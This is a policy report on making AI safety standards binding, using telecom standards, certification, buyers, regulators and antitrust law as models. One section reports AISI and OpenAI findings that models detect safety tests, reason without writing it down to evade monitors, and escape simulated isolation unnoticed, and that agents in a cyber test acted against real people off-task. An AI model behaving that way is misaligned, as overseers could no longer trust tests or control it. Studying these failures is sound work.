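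The regulator can also check the result without asking the designers. In September 2023 France's radio agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which had been on the market for almost three years. The agency had measured 5.74 watts per kilogram in a test that simulates a phone in the hand or a trouser pocket, above the European limit of 4. Apple disputed the method but issued a software update for France, which the agency accepted.

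Separating the two jobs doesn't guarantee a good limit. Critics of ICNIRP argue that it pays too little attention to possible effects other than heating. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission decided in 2019 to keep its 1996 limits. A federal court ruled in 2021 that the commission hadn't adequately explained its conclusion that they still protected people against harms other than cancer. The court didn't find the limits unsafe, but the case shows that an independent regulator can also leave a rule unchanged for too long.

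The AI field could copy this separation. Scientists and governments would decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and developers would work out how to keep their models below that level. The most important decision, where to set the limit, would then be taken away from the companies with the most to gain from a lenient one.

The danger from an AI model is harder to measure than the energy from a phone. A laboratory can put a phone against a dummy head and measure how much energy the head absorbs, and another laboratory should get a similar result. No comparable instrument exists for measuring how much an AI model helps an attacker, which depends on the attacker's skill, patience and other tools. The body that sets the limit would also have to choose the test, and would need developers' engineers to explain what their models can do. Phone makers also have less reason to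 resist limits than AI developers do, since transmitting less power saves battery, while restricting a model may drive customers away.

### 3GPP as a model for AI

In *Achieving Global AI Governance* (November 2024), Galmar proposed 3GPP as a model for AI. He worked on 3G phones as a junior engineer from 2003 to 2005 and regards 3GPP as a successful example of governing a technology worldwide. He suggests that 3GPP's regional partners could lead work on technical standards for AI.

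Safety guidelines dealt with people's worries about radiation, but Galmar doesn't recall reading any document that assessed his industry's risks to society. He and his colleagues worked to let people watch a video without interruption as they moved between networks, and he didn't foresee that this might contribute to phone addiction. He warns that an AI body with as little input from civil society as 3GPP could cause further social problems.

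One junior engineer's memory is limited evidence about an organisation with thousands of documents. It is also unclear what 3GPP could have done about addiction, since other companies design the apps, and Galmar accepts that the responsibility is shared. AI developers would have less of an excuse, because they train the model that talks to the user. But Galmar's example does show that the separation that worked for radiation protected people only against a harm that someone outside the industry had already identified and measured.

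Supporters of the telecom model can point out that security has improved with each generation of mobile networks. 3G phones, unlike 2G phones, could check that the network was genuine. 4G had to be at least as secure as earlier generations, and 5G can hide the subscriber's identity. Competitors agreed on these changes even though few customers choose a phone because of its encryption. This is good evidence that an industry body can raise security over time.

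The pace would be a serious problem for AI, though. GEA-1 stayed in the standard for about 15 years and in new phones for longer. The concealed identity took decades to arrive, and some 5G customers still don't have it. Phone users could tolerate such delays because each attack usually affected only people near a particular radio. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would put many more people at risk, and a second version of the safeguard might come too late to protect them.

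Much of the pressure to improve also came from outsiders. The researchers who broke GEA-1 and tested operators' networks could buy ordinary phones and fairly cheap radio equipment, and didn't need a manufacturer's permission. But the developer of a closed AI model can block outside researchers' accounts and doesn't have to show them its internal models or monitoring. An AI standards body would have to make access for outside researchers a condition of membership.

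## How a specification becomes binding: tests, certification, buyers and law

3GPP can't punish a company that ignores its specifications. Phone makers follow them anyway, mostly because operators won't stock a phone that hasn't passed the tests and governments ban radio equipment that exceeds legal limits. An AI standards body would need someone who could refuse a model in the same way, and tests good enough to justify the refusal.

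### How a phone passes or fails

A conformance test is a defined procedure that shows whether a product meets a specification. One of the simplest tests measures how strongly a 4G phone transmits. According to 3GPP's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power*, this power has limits because a phone that transmits too strongly may interfere with other channels or systems, and one that transmits too weakly works in a smaller area.

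The laboratory connects the phone's antenna sockets to an instrument that imitates a base station and repeatedly sends commands to raise the phone's transmit power. After at least 200 milliseconds, the laboratory measures the phone's average power over at least one millisecond. On most frequency bands, the phone should reach 23 dBm (about 200 milliwatts).

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 21 dBm (126 mW) | 25 dBm (316 mW) |
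| Pass mark in the test | 20.3 dBm (107 mW) | 25.7 dBm (372 mW) |

The laboratory repeats this measurement in hot and cold conditions, at high and low supply voltage, and at various frequencies and channel widths. A single band can require 90 measurements, and the phone has to stay within the range in all of them.

The pass mark is 0.7 dB wider than the specification at each end so that errors in the laboratory's instruments don't fail a good phone. This also lets some bad phones pass. A phone that transmits 26.4 dBm, about 38% above the maximum, could pass in a laboratory whose readings are 0.7 dB too low. The European Commission has objected to the tolerance for maximum power in the European standard for 4G phones, in a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For 5G, 3GPP lists the permitted measurement error for each range of frequencies and channel widths, starting at 0.7 dB, so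 everyone knows how far a result could be wrong.

Keeping such tests current takes a lot of work. At its June 2023 plenary, 3GPP made more than 100 changes to one volume of 5G phone tests, according to ETSI's published change history. Many only added another combination of frequencies. In December 2023, 3GPP replaced the contents of the volume's Release 17 edition with a pointer to the next release. An AI body could do the same so that nobody could choose an older, easier edition of a test.

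### Certification, and why operators insist on it

Before operators shared test results, a manufacturer might have had to repeat much the same tests for each operator. Six operators started the Global Certification Forum (GCF) to avoid this. GCF says its members now include more than 120 operators and 170 device manufacturers, and that it certifies over 600 new devices a year.

A manufacturer first has its device tested against the specifications, then checks that it works with other companies' equipment and runs field trials on live networks. The results go into a compliance folder, and the manufacturer declares the device certified. GCF has a procedure for challenging a certificate. PTCRB, a similar scheme, mainly covers North American frequencies, and the two accept each other's test data, according to Bureau Veritas' *PTCRB and GCF testing*.

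Both schemes are voluntary, but ABI Research's *5G Certification for Quectel* reports that most operators require GCF certification from manufacturers that want to enter the European market. This mainly limits which phones operators sell, since someone who buys an uncertified phone abroad can often still use it. That limit is usually enough to make manufacturers that depend on operators' shops and contracts seek certification.

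Network equipment has a separate security scheme called NESAS, run by the GSMA, the operators' trade association. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its products and handles newly discovered flaws. A laboratory then tests the equipment against security assurance specifications written by 3GPP's security group. For instance, it scans a base station for undocumented open network ports and sends it malformed messages to see whether it crashes. The original scheme produces reports instead of a certificate, and each operator judges the results for itself. Germany's cybersecurity agency later added a certificate based on the scheme.

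The audit matters because a laboratory tests only one version of the software. If a researcher finds a flaw a year later, the operator depends on the manufacturer's procedure for fixing it. AI models have the same problem, since developers keep changing them after release.

Operators enforce these standards because bad equipment costs them money. When a phone drops calls, customers complain, and they usually blame the network. But operators have this motive only for problems that hurt their business. The Spanish operators that didn't enable optional 5G privacy protections were buyers too, and had little reason to refuse equipment over a risk their customers never noticed.

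### Licences and equipment law

Governments regulate some of what operators would neglect. An operator needs a licence to use its frequencies, and the licence limits its transmitters' emissions. If the operator interferes with neighbouring spectrum users, the regulator can fine it or revoke the licence. European law also requires phones to use the spectrum efficiently and not to endanger anyone's health, whoever sells them. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise a phone before it goes on sale.

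Sometimes the law has required a particular standard. A 1987 European directive reserved frequencies for the system that became GSM, and the EU didn't open them to other technologies until 2009. Governments can also require operators to refuse service to certain phones. When Australia's 3G networks closed in 2024, its regulator required operators to cut off phones that couldn't reach the emergency number over 4G. The operators, as buyers, enforced this safety rule because the law made them, though they would have preferred to keep those customers.

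Legal standards can lag years behind technical specifications. ETSI's *IMT cellular networks; Harmonised Standard for access to radio spectrum* (2024), the European standard for 5G phones, came out in October 2024 and still followed Release 15, whose functions 3GPP had frozen in March 2019. Manufacturers could use other routes to legal approval in the meantime. In AI, a single developer would release more than a dozen flagship models during a delay of five and a half years.

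### Law enters the specification without a vote

Under Article 3 of its Working Procedures, 3GPP includes national and regional legal requirements in its specifications as options, and its technical groups aren't supposed to debate them.

The phone contains the option but applies it only when the network switches it on. For example, when a base station on one American band broadcasts the code NS_20, the phone must limit its total power between 2000 and 2005 megahertz to 7 dBm (5 milliwatts), a fortieth of its usual maximum.

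3GPP's *6.2 Transmit power* requires one class of very-high-frequency 5G device to reach a transmit power of at least 40 dBm in its strongest direction on three of the four bands listed. Regulators set the maximum, and the specification's references include the FCC's power limits.

A standard that incorporates a legal requirement also depends on the law's timetable. According to a 3GPP draft, the radio group kept one requirement in brackets and suspended its test in 2021 while the FCC was updating some of the corresponding emission limits. But as with radiation limits, a manufacturer can't block the rule by voting against it.

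A clause like this would help an AI body overcome blocking minorities. In the earlier example, six developers voting under the 71% rule could agree on only two weeks of outside testing before release. If one country's law required four weeks, the common document would include a four-week option for that country even if the developers objected. Other governments could then adopt that option without writing their own.

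However, a radio limit largely protects the country that sets it, because signals fade with distance. A filter used in only one country protects its people much less, because someone abroad could plan an attack on them with an unfiltered version of the model. The four-week test would work somewhat better, because any flaws it revealed would matter everywhere, but a developer could still release the model elsewhere first.

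The law also has to be specific. Engineers can copy a figure like "7 dBm" into a specification, but not a duty to assess and reduce risks to society, which is roughly what European law requires of the developers of the most capable models. If legislators leave the details to a standards body and the body waits for the law, neither will write them. The clause would therefore need a government agency with enough technical staff to set specific limits.

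Accommodating some national laws would make the common standard worse. 3GPP already allows for countries that restrict encryption, and an AI body might have to include an exemption for a government's favourite developer, or China's rule that chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". I would let national options add to the common requirements but not remove any. A country could still pass a weaker law, but a developer that relied on it would have to report that its model didn't meet the common standard there.

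### Who could refuse an AI model

AI has no single equivalent of the phone operator, but several kinds of organisation could refuse to deal with a developer that failed a safety test. Some already refuse things for other reasons.

| Organisation | What it could refuse | What it refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | To host a model, or to rent out computers for training it | Mostly customers who break their terms of use |
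| Large customers | To buy access to a model | Suppliers without adequate security and data protection |
| Insurers | To cover a developer or the companies that use its models | Some generative AI risks, often whatever the safeguards |
| Government buyers | To let officials use a model | Some products, usually over data security |
| Regulators | To allow a model on the market | In China, public services that haven't been through an official assessment; elsewhere, occasional products |

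Cloud companies look most like operators, because they sell other companies' models to many customers. In January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, within about ten days of its release. Microsoft said it had tested the model first. Around the same time, Cisco researchers tried 50 harmful requests on R1 and it refused none of them, but both cloud companies continued to offer it.

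Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest that most operators don't. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and build competing models, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A cloud company that refused a rival's model on safety grounds would invite suspicion that it was protecting its own. A common test would help, because the company could cite a result it hadn't produced itself. But refusing its own model would still be expensive, and it wouldn't lose customers by keeping a model that harmed only people who weren't its customers.

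Insurers have started to refuse AI business. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude generative AI. Excluding every model equally gives developers no reason to improve. To give them one, an insurer would have to cover only developers that passed a test, and for that it would need evidence that passing lowers losses.

Government buyers could act faster, since they can write a test into their contracts without a new law. So far they have mostly worried about who can see their data. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. A developer would take seriously a requirement from several large governments at once. But a developer with enough private customers could sell a tested model to officials and an untested one to everyone else, so the contract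 should cover every model the developer sells.

Regulators can refuse a product on behalf of people who aren't its customers. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023 over privacy. The European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release but can't block their release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI hopes to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

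China has something close to equipment approval for chatbots. A company must register with the authorities before it offers one to the public, and technical requirements from 2024 set numerical pass marks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer. These pass marks are as clear as the rule for a phone's transmission power. But the questions mainly concern political and illegal content, so a pass is little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

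Buyers can't refuse a model that its developer never sells, although AISI notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company that rents computers to the developer could in principle object, but it normally can't see what runs on them. Only a regulator with a right to inspect would have both the access and the motive to object to an internal model. Buyers would be more useful for ordinary security and product safeguards, where they can easily refuse a supplier.

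### How far a test result can be trusted

Two laboratories that measure the same phone should get nearly the same result, but the result of testing an AI model depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. The first tester might report that the model is safe and the second that it is dangerous, without either making a mistake. Better tools or instructions could also raise the 5%.

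Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In a standard test that allowed them an hour, the older model would have failed and the newer one would have passed, though a patient attacker could have defeated both.

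Even a perfect test score is limited evidence that a filter works. If testers send 300 harmful requests and the filter stops all of them, they can be 95% confident only that it lets through fewer than about one in 100 similar requests. To show with the same confidence that it lets through fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million requests without a failure. The calculation also holds only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers, who look for whatever the testers missed.

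A phone behaves the same way in a laboratory as elsewhere unless someone designs it not to. Volkswagen designed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less until the tests were over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

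Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on the road, and phones go through field trials. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models while they work, usually with a second model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. But this monitoring is also becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

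According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student at most about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would miss anything the model worked out without writing it down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The figures don't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

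Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the same two abilities and expect the trend to continue. Models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Even so, an AI standards body shouldn't assume that a test that relies on reading one model's reasoning will work on the next.

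AISI also told models to break out of simulated isolated systems while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest of these systems, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

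The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Counting those runs, it escaped unnoticed only about 16% of the time. The higher figure is better for judging what the model could do if someone removed its tendency to refuse, and the lower one for judging how often it would escape unnoticed in this test. But a developer would rather publish 16% and a critic 45%, and if the limit were 20%, the model would pass on the lower figure and fail on the higher one. The specification would have to fix which runs count, which version of the model to test and which safeguards to leave on.

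Realistic tests can also be dangerous. For one cyberattack test, AISI gave AI agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by October. But the more a tester cuts an agent off from the real world, the easier it may be for the agent to detect that the setting is fake. Telecom engineers don't face this trade-off, because testing a phone by having it transmit into a cable poses no danger to people.

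### What an auditor can check today

Some requirements don't depend on measuring a model. For example, an outsider can check AISI's own changes by trying to reach the internet from inside the test system and looking at the records to see whether monitoring was on during each run. Two competent auditors should agree on the results, as two radio laboratories would.

| Requirement | How an auditor could check it |
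|---|---|
| No employee can copy a model alone | Ask one to try |
| The developer tests every new model before internal use | Compare the dates of the tests with records of first use |
| The safety report describes the model that customers get | Compare version numbers, instructions and filters |
| The developer reports serious incidents on time | Compare its internal records with its reports |

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and checks like these would give the auditors specific tasks. The mobile industry already combines such checks with product tests in NESAS. An AI body could start with the audits and add model tests as those tests become reliable enough.

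It would risk stopping there. Ngo and colleagues found that in 3GPP's work on 6G, testability across vendors seems to predict well which ideas survive. This is sensible for radio, where an untestable feature probably won't work between two companies' products. In AI safety, the same habit would fill the standard with document checks and leave out dangerous capabilities, which are the reason for having a standard. A developer could have excellent records and still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

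Incident reporting is hard to audit because an auditor can't check reports against incidents that nobody wrote down. One solution is to require developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do, which neither staff nor agents can alter, and to let the auditor choose which days to examine. Suppose a developer hid 20 incidents in a year, each on a different day. An auditor who picked 50 days at random and recognised any incident in the logs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer hid only one incident, the chance would be about 14%, so this method would detect repeated concealment much more reliably than a single case.

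## The bodies that write AI safety requirements now, and the antitrust limits on them

An auditor can only check a developer against a written requirement. Several organisations already write requirements for AI, but most of their finished documents cover how a company should manage its work and let the company decide how dangerous a model may be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body that could write stricter requirements. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, will limit what they can decide through it.

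### Standards from ISO, ETSI and NIST

ISO and the IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of China and the United States, and each has one vote. A draft normally becomes an international standard if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Developers can send experts through their national bodies but can't vote themselves.

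The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. The company has to name the people responsible, assess risks to users and society, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it explains why. Outside auditors can certify the company, as they did Anthropic in January 2025.

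Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers can hold the same certificate even if one would release a model that the other would hold back. The certificate does show that a developer keeps records an auditor can examine. SC 42 could in principle add limits on dangerous capabilities, but ISO standards usually take two or three years to write.

In January 2026 ETSI, 3GPP's European partner, published EN 304 223, a standard for protecting AI systems from attack. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement and address threats such as tampering with training data. Customers want AI products that attackers can't manipulate, so companies have a commercial reason to follow the standard. They have less commercial reason to limit what paying customers can do with a model, and the standard mostly doesn't cover such limits.

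In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it describes a process and sets no pass marks. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI employs the kind of experts an AI standards body would need. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the administration replaced its first choice of CAISI director because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A strict rule against industry ties would exclude many of the few people who know how to test these models.

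### The European law that waited for its standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards organisations, to write standards supporting the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, was supposed to finish by April 2025. The standards cover subjects like risk management, data quality and human oversight for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law.

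JTC 21 missed the deadline, and its first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only at the end of October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting the committee publish a draft after one successful vote instead of two and by asking a small group of experts to finish the slowest documents.

EU lawmakers then postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already had safety rules, such as toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. Enforcing the law before anyone had worked out the details would have been hard on companies. But the postponement also gave companies that disliked the rules another 12 to 16 months without them, so they have less reason to help a committee meet its next deadline. A strict default that applied until the standards were ready would have given them more reason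 to help.

None of this delayed the rules for frontier models, because the AI Act treats general-purpose models separately.

### A code written without a vote

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a faster method. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. About 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts but had no vote. The work began in September 2024 and ended in July 2025, roughly two months late.

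The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models, names four risks that every developer must assess. These are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must report to the Commission on each model. It must also get an outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. It has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

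OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

The code is the nearest thing to a binding common requirement for frontier models. Drafting took less than a year, partly because no developer could block it. However, developers still define many of their own risk levels, and many could use the exception for those that can't find an evaluator while evaluators are scarce. The method also depends on the Commission choosing good experts, since the people who commented on the drafts couldn't outvote bad ones.

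### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes reports on how its members test models and design their safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

According to Thomas, every major American frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum by April 2026. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO". A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The Forum can't require a company to join or punish a member that ignores its reports, and no agency supervises it. It has therefore been most useful for sharing information, where members gain from taking part.

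### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

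The body would choose benchmarks and call any model that scored above certain thresholds "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. It would test these models for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Government laboratories would help with tests that involve national security. The developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones. It would replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter, much more often than 3GPP issues a release.

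At first, developers would submit models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Thirty days is about a third of the time between Anthropic's recent flagship releases, so the review would matter commercially. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could submit its model two days before launch and still follow the proposal.

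Hassabis lists good practices for developers, such as strong cybersecurity and checks on key staff, but the body would only encourage these practices at first. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary". That power, which 3GPP doesn't have, creates most of the antitrust trouble.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei instead wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred an American-led international forum inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three agreed that the rules should cover only the few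 most capable models.

### The authority planned by three developers

At first the proposal seemed likely to get government backing. In July Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

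Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The known details of its design come from unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

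The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports don't explain how it would make members comply.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the authority's members would compete with a large company that didn't have to follow their rules.

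### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The developer monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

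The accord had no dates until a December meeting with the government's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by then.

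A company can meet the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan. The January deadline is more demanding, but each company could still write its own internal minimum. An auditor might then confirm that all six companies had followed their own standards, even if one standard was much weaker than the others. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

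The accord has wider support among developers than the planned authority, because Meta signed it. It also brings together six companies that need a common set of controls within weeks. If they agreed on one at their regular meetings, the auditors' reports would be much easier to compare.

### FINRA and 3GPP as models

Brokerage firms compete as fiercely as AI developers do, but they can't leave FINRA and stay in business. The table compares FINRA with 3GPP and with what is known about the planned authority.

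| | FINRA | 3GPP | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal securities law | None | None reported |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for brokerage firms | No | No |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None | None |
| Who votes | A board, most of whose members come from outside the industry | Individual Members, with 71% needed | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | None for ignoring a specification | Not announced |

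The planned authority takes its name and inspiration from a regulator, but so far it has more in common with 3GPP. Unlike 3GPP, it has no buyers who insist on its standards.

FINRA can also change its rules quickly. Thomas explains that a minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. An AI body could treat new test questions as minor changes and revisions of the main requirements as major ones. Any change that made a test easier should count as major, since a dangerous model could otherwise pass during the 60 days.

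FINRA's record is mixed, though. According to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites, FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk ones. SLCG had found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be a harsh judge. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

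### Private or supervised

The case for a private body starts with speed and expertise. An industry-funded body could pay experts market salaries, act without waiting for Congress, and, like 3GPP, admit foreign companies without a treaty. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, thought an industry body would be better than direct government regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary commitments that developers made with the White House a positive step in many ways but thinks they leave questions unanswered.

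3GPP supports part of this case, since its members have produced good specifications for decades without a government supervisor. But those members wanted their products to be compatible. A private AI body would probably do well at writing incident forms and shared test methods, but badly at setting limits that would reduce its members' sales.

Thomas wants Congress to fix this by making membership compulsory. A new agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation. Each developer would have a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model scored above a threshold in a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

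The agency would need the final say for constitutional reasons as well. American courts don't let Congress give a private body the power to make or enforce law without government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body could therefore pull a model off the market quickly only if an agency could review the case just as quickly.

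FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas thinks the smaller number would make developers easier to watch, but he concedes that each would also have much more influence. He isn't very worried that the largest developers would write rules to keep out newcomers, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model can also afford to comply.

The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it has an interest too. Its complaint would be weaker if the founders published their voting rules and gave outsiders seats before writing the first test.

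Other critics doubt that voluntary rules will ever become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads an AI safety organisation, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic argument for voluntary rules but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the rules compulsory. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only if they work well, but he doesn't explain who would decide this. If the developers did, they could delay compulsory testing for years by finding faults in the tests, many of which would be real.

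### What American antitrust law allows

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The government can sue, and so can injured customers and competitors, who normally receive three times their losses if they win.

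Courts usually judge safety standards under the rule of reason, but they have punished companies that abused such standards. In *Hydrolevel*, the boiler case, the court held a standards body liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even though it hadn't approved their actions. An AI standards body would therefore need to supervise everyone who answered questions in its name.

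*Allied Tube*, decided in 1988, concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a model electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. An expert panel had approved a proposal to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in more kinds of building. To keep plastic pipe out, steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. It failed by 394 votes to 390.

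The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules, but a jury still awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million, to be tripled. The companies argued that they were only petitioning governments, which is legally protected. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. A developer that filled a meeting with allies to ban a rival's safeguard could face a similar claim, even if each ally had a valid vote.

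The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its plans in time owes only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of triple. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A body run by three developers for their own benefit might not qualify, which gives those developers a legal reason to admit outsiders.

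### Why a test is safer than a delay

A common test can help customers compare products, and each developer can still build and sell whatever it likes. But if developers agree to delay releasing their models, customers directly lose earlier access to them. The ranking below is rough and based on older cases, since courts have said little about AI agreements.

| What the developers agree on | Antitrust risk |
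|---|---|
| A public test method that anyone may use | Low |
| Warning each other about a security flaw | Low, if they don't discuss prices or launch plans |
| Running the test before each release and publishing the result | Fairly low |
| Not releasing a model that fails | Moderate, and higher if they chose the pass mark to exclude a rival |
| Waiting a fixed time before any release | High |
| Not building a more capable model before a certain date | Very high |

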